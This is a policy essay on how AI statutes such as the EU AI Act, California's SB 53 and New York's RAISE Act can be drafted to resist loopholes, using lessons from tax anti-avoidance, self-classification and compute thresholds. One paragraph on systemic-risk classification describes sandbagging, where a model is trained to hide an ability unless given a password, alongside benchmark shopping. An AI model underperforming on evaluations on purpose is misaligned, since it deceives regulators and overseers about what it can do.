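# Writing AI Laws That Resist Loopholes, with Lessons from Tax Anti-Avoidance Rules

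## Avoidance, evasion and the AI laws now in force

Avoidance means arranging one's affairs to escape a rule while still obeying its words. Tax authorities have fought it for about a century. Technology companies now face a similar temptation under the first broad statutes on artificial intelligence (AI), and the drafters of those statutes can learn from the tax authorities' mixed experience.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) suggests that AI firms might avoid the European Union's (EU) AI Act much as seed producers avoided its rules on genetically modified organisms. When the EU began to regulate these organisms, seed producers turned to nuclear radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which also alter a plant's genes, and bred crops with qualities much like those of the modified ones. The regulation did not cover these crops because they were not legally "genetically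 modified". The producers defeated the regulation if lawmakers were worried about altered crops in general, but if the worry was only about the particular laboratory technique, they did roughly what lawmakers wanted.

Evasion is escaping a rule by breaking it, usually through concealment or false statements. Avoidance is escaping a rule without breaking it, by using a loophole, which is a gap between what a law's words cover and what its makers wanted to achieve. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001), a study of tax and accounting practice, gives examples of both. A taxpayer who packs undeclared cash in a suitcase and takes it abroad evades tax. When the government proposed value added tax (VAT) on heating fuel, some British institutions, including university residences, avoided it by selling their boilers, which stayed in the basement, to a separate company.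 The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the VAT as a business, and sold the residences hot water, which carried no VAT.

Much conduct is hard to classify as either avoidance or evasion. Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019) credits the legal scholar Leo Katz with coining the word "avoision" for it in 1996. Yew and colleagues use the word slightly differently, for conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and saves the firm money. Most tax lawyers would call that avoidance, so the plainer word will do. Scholars also disagree about how much the distinction matters. The views collected in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* range from treating avoidance as ordinary tax planning to lumping it in with fraud. McBarnet's own point is that the legality of a scheme is only a claim until a court rules. A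 planner who loses in court on an arguable case still escapes most of the penalties and stigma that an evader faces.

### Rules and standards

Anyone drafting a law against such conduct has to choose how much of its content to settle in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the content beforehand, while a standard, such as a requirement to drive reasonably, leaves a court or regulator to work it out afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because the lawmaker has to investigate the subject and commit to an answer. Standards cost more to follow, because each person must guess what a judge will later think reasonable, and more to enforce, because the judge must then decide. The extra cost of writing a rule arises once, but the extra costs of a standard recur with every act and every case, so rules suit conduct that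 many people engage in often.

Kaplow also argued that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to comply with it. He distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be one number or a hundred pages, and a standard can also be simple or detailed. A speed limit can penalize a careful driver on an empty road because it is simple, and a more detailed rule, also written in advance, could exempt that driver.

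McBarnet's research on what she calls "creative compliance", much of it done with the legal scholar Christopher Whelan, is hard to reconcile with Kaplow's second argument. Precise wording can also serve as "recipes for avoidance", because a well-advised company that wants to stay outside a rule gains from knowing exactly where it stops. British banks, for instance, paid bonuses in shares because shares carried no national insurance contributions. When Parliament extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, the banks switched to fine wine, which was as easy to turn into cash but did not trade on an exchange.

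Her best example is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in the group accounts, and company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. So A and its bank each took half the shares and appointed half the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. A could therefore win every board vote without meeting either test, and B's debts stayed out of A's group accounts.

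Parliament replied in 1989 with something much closer to a standard, which depended on whether the parent actually exercised dominance over the other company. Lawmakers deliberately refused to define it further. Companies then set up 50-50 joint ventures and claimed that neither partner exercised control, so the debts appeared in neither partner's accounts. A broad accounting principle that companies should report the substance of a transaction, whatever its legal form, took nine years and four drafts to adopt. Companies' demands for guidance produced worked examples that some then read as new rules. McBarnet concluded that better drafting would not be enough unless companies and their advisers also changed their attitudes. That may be right, but it gives little help to someone drafting a bill. The narrower lesson from her cases is that standards make avoidance harder without ending it, and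 that requests for clarity weaken them.

### Four AI statutes

The EU and three American states have passed laws aimed at the riskiest or most capable AI. As of early December 2026, two of the four laws apply, one of them only in part.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and on the most powerful general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by field, and from August 2028 for the rest (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo judged the amendment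 more cosmetic than real. If so, firms have gained 16 months to study much the same text before the duties for the listed uses apply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as foundation models (models suited to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same scope but allows only 72 hours for reports and adds a register of large developers (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises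 the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028.

These statutes mix rules and standards. The 10^26 figure is a rule. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" sets numerical thresholds (50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage) but also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which is a standard. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York prescribes particular safety tests, so it remains open how much testing is enough.

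The case for clear rules also depends on who must obey them. Kaplow's argument for such rules is strong for the EU's high-risk duties, which will fall on a great many firms, most of them with no wish to exploit loopholes. The American laws put their main duties on a handful of very rich developers with excellent lawyers, the sort of firms McBarnet studied. A precise rule saves little there because it has so few firms to guide.

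### When avoidance pays

Pollman quotes a simple condition from the tax scholar Victor Fleischer: planning around a rule is rational so long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. A fuller version allows for the possibility that the scheme fails. Avoidance pays when

$$S > R + p \times L$$

where S is the compliance cost saved, R is the cost of restructuring the product or the firm, p is the chance that the scheme fails, and L is the loss if it does. L has two parts: the fine, and the compliance cost itself, since the firm then has to comply after all.

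The published estimates of S for the EU Act differ tenfold. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the European Commission's figure of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. Yew and colleagues cite estimates as high as €400,000, or 17% on top of development costs. They also cite the Act's top tier of fines, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but that tier is for prohibited practices. A firm that breaches the high-risk duties faces a fine under Article 99(4) of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

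If a redesign that moves the system out of the high-risk category costs €100,000 (an assumed figure, for illustration), the net saving under the high estimate of €400,000 is €300,000. Dividing this by L gives the chance of failure at which avoidance stops saving money.

| Firm | Highest fine | Loss on failure | Avoidance pays if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €300.4 million | 0.1% |
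| Turnover of €400 million | €15 million | €15.4 million | 1.9% |
| Small firm, turnover of €10 million | €300,000 | €700,000 | 43% |
| Any firm, if failure brings no fine | €0 | €400,000 | 75% |

In theory, the Act deters big firms almost completely but small ones hardly at all. With the Commission's top estimate of €40,400 and a redesign that again costs a quarter of the saving, the limit for the €400 million firm drops to 0.2%.

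In practice the bottom row may be more realistic, for large firms as well. For a scheme to "fail", an authority has to notice it, contest it and win, and then still want to punish a firm that had an arguable case. Britain's accounting watchdog got strong new powers in 1991. By 2001 it had used the principle of substance over form once, against a small company, and no director had been made to pay the costs that courts could impose. McBarnet attributes this largely to the enforcers' caution, because losing a case would have encouraged imitators. That is one regulator in one field, and there is no record yet of how the EU's authorities will treat avoidance of high-risk duties that do not start until late 2027. But if the worst likely outcome is an order to comply from then on, a scheme with an even chance of failing is still worth trying for the firm.

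The American fines are small for the firms they apply to. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $3 million for a repeat violation. By definition, a large developer has at least $500 million in revenue, so these fines are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue. Such a firm's decision depends almost entirely on S and R.

### Frictions

The restructuring cost R usually includes much more than lawyers' fees. Tax scholars use "frictions" to mean constraints outside the tax law, such as transaction costs and accounting consequences, that make a workaround unattractive. David Schizer's *Frictions as a Constraint on Tax Planning* (2001) compares sections 1259 and 1260 of the US tax code, which use the same wording against two kinds of deal in financial derivatives. On paper, taxpayers could get around either section by modestly changing the deal's economic return. They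 commonly did so under section 1259 but rarely under section 1260, because the workaround there needed a derivative that securities dealers could not supply. Gentry and Schizer, in *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging*, later studied 61 public offerings, worth $24 billion, of securities that let investors hedge shares for tax reasons. They found evidence of non-tax costs that explain why taxpayers often prefer private deals with dealers.

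Fleischer's own list of constraints is wider and includes legal limits, transaction costs, and professional, ethical and political constraints. Pollman adds two more in *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), her summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. One is public tolerance. Uber, which classed its drivers as something other than employees, faced more oversight and restrictions on its licence to operate after a run of scandals in 2017. The other is bundling, since a company that wants California's engineers and investors also has to accept California's taxes. This constraint is weak where a company can easily choose one law without accepting the others. Facebook had handled the data of 1.5 billion users through Ireland, where corporate taxes were low, and then changed its terms of service to put those users under its American headquarters, where privacy law was looser.

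For AI the same distinction probably matters most. A workaround that makes the product worse, such as training a model with less computing power to stay under a threshold, requires the firm to give up something it badly wants, while one that needs only a new contract term or a relabelled purpose requires almost no sacrifice. Schizer advised tax drafters that the law need not block a transaction that a friction already blocks, which would let drafters of an AI bill concentrate on the easy workarounds. Relying on frictions is risky because they change with the market. If developers learn to get the same ability out of less computing power, they can stay under the threshold without making the product worse, even though the statute has not changed.

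## Definitions, exemptions and self-classification in AI laws

If frictions already block the expensive workarounds, the ones to worry about require only a new contract term or label. AI statutes leave many such openings because the firm usually decides whether a definition, exemption or category fits its product. Yew and colleagues sorted the openings in the EU AI Act into three tiers: escaping the law's scope, fitting an exemption, and qualifying for a category with lighter requirements. They judged whether a manoeuvre defeats the Act's purpose by consulting its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its aims. The Act's aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, supporting innovation, and keeping competition fair between large and small firms.

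Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system in its work. The Act places most of the duties on the provider.

### Escaping the scope

To count as an AI system under the Act, a product must run on machines and be designed for "varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". A firm could therefore place an employee between the system and the outcome, call the output advice, and argue that the product has no autonomy. Yew and colleagues call this a human veneer. This tactic would defeat the aim of preventing harm, because people tend to over-rely on AI advice and carry its errors and biases into their own decisions.

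The argument looks weak as a way out of the whole Act, because the same definition lists "recommendations" among a system's outputs, and a recommendation is something that a person then accepts or ignores. Having a reviewer also does not keep a system from being classified as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

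In a variant, ordinary software replaces the employee. Recital 12 excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A firm could have an AI model label or score its data in advance, then have a simple hand-written rule act on the results. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing", because firms more often pretend that plain software is AI. The word "solely" counts against this design. So does the Commission's draft, which would assess split designs as a whole where the parts jointly influence a decision about a person.

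The last way to avoid the Act is geographical. The Act applies to firms based outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a European lender hires a company abroad whose staff read an AI system's assessments and send back their own decisions. The lender could say that it uses human decisions and no AI output. Recital 22 covers much of this. It extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is "intended to be used in the Union", with the stated aim "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". Yew and colleagues think the human step still leaves room for argument, but EU courts read provisions in light of such aims, which would count against the firm.

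A definition can also cover the wrong systems when no firm is trying to exploit it. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Assembly version of New York's RAISE Act. It defined AI by its ability to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, although the bill's provisions on the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) plainly concerned generative systems. They advise lawmakers to regulate uses and impacts and to rely sparingly on technical features. The EU's list of high-risk uses follows that advice, but a firm can change a stated use more easily than a technical feature, because it can rewrite a brochure without re-engineering the system.

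### Fitting an exemption

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and it does not clearly exclude commercial research. Firms could label market-directed work as research, keep the findings secret, and let data or models "leak" into products later. Yew and colleagues argue that this would defeat the aims of openness and fair competition. Their objection to secrecy is weaker, because the exemption does not require publication, and a firm that keeps its research private is hardly exploiting a gap. The leak is a better example of a loophole, although the Act applies to a model once it ends up in a commercial product.

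They draw a comparison with Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme were not for scientific research. Japan began a new programme the following year.

The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems "released under free and open-source licenses". It does not apply to high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, so it is of little use to the firms with the most to avoid. Open-source general-purpose models get a partial exemption under Article 53(2), unless they carry systemic risk. Firms can exploit this exemption through "open-washing", which means publishing a model but withholding documentation, restricting the licence, or releasing something too expensive for anyone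 else to run. Recital 102 justifies the exemption by open-source AI's contribution to research and the economy, which an unusable release does not make. The Commission narrowed the gap in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, under which licences limited to research or non-commercial use do not qualify.

A newer opening for avoidance comes from the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Act always exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus specifies that one unit on the market is enough to qualify. A provider that lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring tool by 1 December 2027 can therefore go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties. It has to leave the design largely unchanged, which is a real constraint in a field where products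 change every few months, but less so for a simple scoring tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Landing in a lighter category

Education is on the Act's high-risk list, while general-purpose models carry fewer duties. Yew and colleagues therefore expect some firms to present a product for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them.

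A provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses is in a strong position. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. A narrow product description thus moves the heaviest duties to the customer, which may be a school or a small employer. The Omnibus partly addressed this by requiring the original provider to give the new one sufficient documentation, a list of known limitations and access for testing, with fines for failing to do so. But none of this applies where the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer need only add a sentence saying so to its documentation to leave the customer with the duties while keeping the information needed to meet them. That defeats the Act's aim of placing responsibility with whoever can best reduce the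 harm.

Deployers, in turn, have an incentive to avoid becoming providers. A deployer becomes a provider by making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, so Yew and colleagues suggest that a deployer might steer a model with prompts instead of retraining it, then claim to have modified nothing. This strategy seems less promising, because the Act defines a substantial modification by whether the change affects compliance or the intended purpose, and a prompt can affect either.

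The Commission's examples contain an opening that Yew and colleagues do not discuss. The high-risk list covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (human beings, not companies). According to the draft, a system that assesses a company's owner for a company loan is not covered, because the company is the main beneficiary. A lender could therefore require shopkeepers to borrow through one-person companies and run the same score on the same people. The university residences in McBarnet's study similarly used a separate company to avoid VAT on their heating fuel.

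General-purpose models with "systemic risk" fall into a more heavily regulated category. Classification depends partly on the computing power used in training and partly on performance on tests. Yew and colleagues describe two tactics for influencing the test results. "Benchmark shopping" means reporting only the tests on which a model looks unremarkable. "Sandbagging" means making a model underperform on purpose, for instance by training it to hide an ability unless it receives a password. Sandbagging is better classed as evasion than as a lawful manoeuvre, because it conceals what the model can do, much as Volkswagen's "defeat devices" concealed emissions.

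One of the Omnibus's changes shows how to limit the effect of labels. AI in products such as medical devices can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". The new wording excludes systems used solely for convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes. But under the law's next paragraph, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, whatever the provider calls it.

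### The Article 6(3) filter

The high-risk list, Annex III, names specific uses in eight areas, among them employment, education, credit, policing and migration. Article 6(3) then allows a provider to exempt a system that is on the list. The provider checks whether the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
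- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system needs to meet only one of the conditions to pass the filter. The Commission's draft accepts that some risk may remain, and there is no separate test of how dangerous the system is. The provider applies the conditions itself, records its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database. The filter is not available for systems that profile people, meaning that they process personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person.

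The conditions are narrow under the draft. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a procedural task, but software that ranks documents or marks them as "useful" or "less useful" does not. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome is not. The profiling exception excludes even more systems, since most that score job applicants or borrowers evaluate personal aspects of those people. It can also apply unexpectedly, as in one of the Commission's examples, where a tool that checks recruitment decisions for consistency loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters.

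Sandra Wachter's *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) counts this self-assessed filter among the Act's main weaknesses, and Yew and colleagues follow her in suggesting independent assessments. Wachter is also concerned that most providers that accept the high-risk label check their own compliance. Of the Annex III systems, outside bodies currently assess only biometric ones. The narrow reading in the Commission's May 2026 draft addresses some of the criticism, but it is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

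The Omnibus did not change the four conditions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the duty to register systems exempted under the filter, but Parliament and the Council kept it. Recital 22 of the Omnibus calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the final text removed from the registration form both the list of member states where the system is available and the short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk. From December 2027 the database should show that a provider relied on, for example, the "preparatory task" condition, but it will not show why. An authority can still ask for the full assessment if it has a reason to.

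Registration also has a gap that predates the Omnibus. It applies to providers that accept that their system is on the list and claim the exemption. A provider that decides its system was never intended for a listed use registers nothing, so authorities have no entry to look up. Under Article 80, a provider faces a fine if the authority proves that it misclassified a system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, but a provider that made an honest mistake must first be given time to comply.

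### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City has already tried letting firms judge whether a law covers them. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of any automated hiring tool, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as other factors is outside the law, and nobody else can easily see how much weight they give it.

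*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) measured the result by having 155 student investigators check 391 employers as a job seeker would. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted audit reports and 13 (3.3%) had posted notices. An employer with no report might use no such tool, might have decided in good faith that its tool was not covered, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the title refers to this difficulty. Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected each group at more than four-fifths of the rate of the most favoured group. American regulators use that figure as a rule of thumb for discrimination. One explanation for such good results is that employers with worse figures concluded that the law did not apply to them.

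Interviews support that explanation, though they cannot show how common the practice is. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) spoke to 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, though they did not prove that these were violations. The department had received only two complaints, which is unsurprising because candidates who get no notice have no reason to suspect that a tool was used. Complaints could also get lost, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls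 to the city's helpline never reached the department. The official rate of one in 32 therefore reflects the department's review methods more than employers' compliance.

### Colorado's broader test

Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a wider trigger, covering AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. The AI's output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome, so a hiring tool would still have been covered if a recruiter had the final say. Yew and colleagues note that Workday, which sells recruiting software, proposed narrower policies covering only AI that is a "controlling" factor.

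The broad test never applied. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced the statute in May with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision. Take a tool that scores job applicants, where the recruiter weighs the score equally with the CV and the interview and makes the final decision:

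| Law | Test | Is the tool covered? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "Substantially assist or replace" | No, unless the score outweighs every other criterion |
| Colorado, 2024 version | "Substantial factor" | Yes, if the score could alter the outcome |
| Colorado, from 2027 | "Materially influence" | Probably, but open to argument |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Use on the Annex III list, subject to the filter | Yes, because scoring a person is profiling |

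The EU's answer is the clearest in the table because it does not depend on what the recruiter does with the score.

### How hypothetical is the threat?

Yew and colleagues concede that they found little avoidance of the AI Act in practice, that no court had interpreted it, and that some of their manoeuvres might prove implausible. Several of the attempts they use as analogies failed, which should also make a would-be avoider cautious. Japan lost in the International Court of Justice. Defendants in American patent cases could not get profitable work covered by an "experimental use" exemption. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to what it did on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in the state. The Commission's draft now also rejects the human veneer, the split system and the casual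 "general-purpose" label.

So a fair number of the cleverer designs would probably fail if anyone challenged them. The lack of cases proves little either way, because the AI Act's high-risk duties have not started. New York's experience is only a partial substitute. Its fines start at $500, compared with millions of euros under the AI Act, and its law regulates employers, while the AI Act mainly regulates developers. Some of the New York employers with no audit surely have no tool to audit.

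In both New York and the EU, a firm can decide that it is not covered without telling anyone, so authorities may never get the chance to reject a bad argument. An employer in New York can wrongly decide that a score merely assists its recruiters without having to justify that decision to anyone. The same will be true of an EU provider that leaves recruitment out of a product's stated purpose, unless an authority compares the documentation with how customers use the product.

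## Numerical thresholds and how firms stay below them

Firms that classify their own products can usually find a description that suits them. A numerical threshold, such as 10^26 training operations, gives them less room to do this. But a firm can also see exactly how much it must change to stay below the threshold, and if all the duties begin at that point, a very small change can be enough.

### Bunching below a notch

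Economists call a threshold a notch if crossing it makes the total burden jump, and a kink if crossing it changes only the rate on anything above it. Most income taxes have kinks, so a person who earns one pound more than the limit of a tax band pays the higher rate only on that pound. Pakistan's income tax for the self-employed had notches between 2006 and 2009, because the rate for each band applied to a person's whole income. When an income rose from 500,000 to 500,001 rupees, the rate went from 10% to 12.5% and the tax bill grew by about 12,500 rupees.

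A notch creates a range of incomes that nobody should want to earn. The width of the range is

$$\Delta z^D = \frac{\Delta t \cdot z^*}{1 - t - \Delta t}$$

where z* is the income at the line, t is the tax rate below it and Δt is the increase in the rate. At the 500,000 line this comes to 12,500 / 0.875, or about 14,300 rupees. Anybody earning between 500,000 and 514,300 rupees took home less than somebody earning exactly 500,000.

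Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem used about 4 million Pakistani tax returns to measure how people reacted, in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013). They sorted taxpayers into narrow income bands, fitted a smooth curve to the bands well away from each line, and compared the curve's predictions with the actual numbers of taxpayers close to the line. Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, includes the study and gives results for self-employed men at four of the lines. The surplus of people just below a line was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number that the curve predicted per band. The matching shortage extended 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above the line, so the most responsive people had cut their reported income by about 10%.

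Many others did nothing. Of the people the curve placed in the range that nobody should want, between 51% and 86% were still there. Some had misunderstood the tax, as shown by inconsistencies between reported income and self-assessed tax, which were far more common among those who stayed than among those who had moved below the line. Waseem's thesis estimates that bunching would have been two to seven times larger without such frictions. AI developers with legal departments should make fewer of these mistakes, so they will probably respond more sharply to a notch of similar size. The study is weaker evidence about lawful avoidance, because Pakistan rarely audited the self-employed and some of them may have underreported their income.

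An earlier version, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), has two more findings that matter to drafters. Pakistan taxed people as wage earners, at lower rates, if less than half of their income came from self-employment. More taxpayers than expected had a self-employment share just under half, and fewer than expected had one just over it, which suggests that people adjust their legal category as well as their income. When a 2008 reform in effect replaced the wage earners' notches with kinks, the bunching at the old notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced little or none.

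Lawmakers could phase duties in, but this is harder with AI laws than with taxes because some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, cannot be divided. They could still require deeper audits or more frequent reports for larger models. A sudden jump in duties at a threshold also mostly affects developers just above it. A developer planning a training run 5% over a computing threshold can trim it with little effect, while one planning five times the threshold would have to give up 80% of the run's computing power.

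### What the AI laws count

The thresholds in force or about to take effect are these:

| Law | Trigger | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations and an ability to generate language, images or video (indicative) | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations (presumption) | Risk assessment, incident reports and security duties |
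| California and New York, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| California and New York, large frontier developer | The same, and annual revenue above $500 million, counted with affiliates | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. The draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines are not binding (Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*), though firms will plan around them. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself and creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite being above the line, and the Commission can designate a model below it, on grounds such as its abilities or number of users.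 This makes the EU's notch less sharp than the American one, where the rules do not apply to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

The effect of a compute threshold depends partly on which computation counts toward it. Under the EU guidelines, a provider adds up pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces (PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). California and New York count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that work after the main run can therefore push a model over the threshold.

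The state definitions do not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to have an older model write training texts, then 7 × 10^25 to train a new one. The EU counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Under the state laws, the developer could argue that the writing came before the training, so only 7 × 10^25 operations count, which is below the threshold. A regulator could answer that the developer used all that computing power to train the model, and the question is unsettled. None of the laws counts the computing power a model uses once it is running, although a model that can reason for longer before it answers often performs better.

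The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a laboratory funded by investors can train an enormous model without becoming a "large" developer. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, which stops a rich parent company from avoiding it by putting its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. The weak point is therefore control, as it was in the British accounting rules that McBarnet studied. Two companies that each own half of a laboratory, with neither in control, could argue that their revenue does not count. But each would have to share a valuable asset with a rival, and a company that itself already earns billions from AI would gain nothing from the arrangement.

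### Modifying another firm's model

Many firms build on a model that someone else trained, so AI laws need a rule for when those firms become responsible for the result. Under the EU guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025)). The Commission expects this when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier does not know the original figure, the one-third is measured against the relevant legal threshold instead (Mayer Brown, 2025).

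Suppose a firm uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 2 × 10^26. The threshold is one-third of the original figure, or 6.7 × 10^25, so the firm is far below it and does not become a provider. If the firm could not find out the original figure, the threshold would be one-third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24, and the same work would make it a provider. This seems odd, but it gives the modifier a reason to ask for the figure.

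The one-third rule has a stranger effect on the largest models. A firm could use 6 × 10^25 operations to modify that model without reaching the threshold. If it instead trained its own model from scratch with a fifth as many operations, the law would presume systemic risk. Because the fraction is only indicative, the Commission could still find such a large change significant. A firm could also split the work into two modifications of 20% each, but the Commission seems unlikely to treat them separately if the firm planned both from the start.

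California's law counts the operations used in the original training run, so a modified frontier model is still a frontier model. But a developer qualifies as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company continues with another 6 × 10^25, the finished model exceeds the threshold but neither company does. The need to hand over its most valuable asset would discourage the first company from doing this, but that obstacle disappears when the weights are openly published.

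### The distillation clause

Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gains similar abilities. It is an ordinary engineering technique that developers use mainly to make models cheaper to run. It also makes the computing power used to train a model a less reliable guide to its abilities, which is a problem for any law that treats computing power as a sign of ability.

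New York's legislature tried to stop firms from using distillation to stay below the threshold. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million. Hochul had signed on the condition that the Act would later be changed, and she signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley reports that the amended version adopted California's definition almost word for word, which removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million test. The Act is not yet in force, so the clause never applied to anyone.

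To see what the amendment changed, suppose that firm A, with revenue of $2 billion, trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It then trains a student model from scratch on the teacher's answers, using 5 × 10^24 operations, including those that produced the answers. Alternatively, suppose that firm B, an unrelated company with revenue of $50 million, pays for access to the teacher and trains the same student.

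| Law | Teacher, trained by A | Student, trained by A | Student, trained by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | General-purpose duties only, unless the Commission designates it | The same, with B as the provider |
| New York, 2025 text | Covered | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Not covered, unless B had spent over $100 million on frontier models |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

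The student's total is 5 × 10^24 operations, half the number that triggers the EU's presumption and a twentieth of the states' threshold. That total includes the operations used to generate the teacher's answers, which A must count in the EU. The guidelines do not plainly require A to count the teacher's own training too, but the Commission would have a better case for counting it if A had built the teacher only to produce the student.

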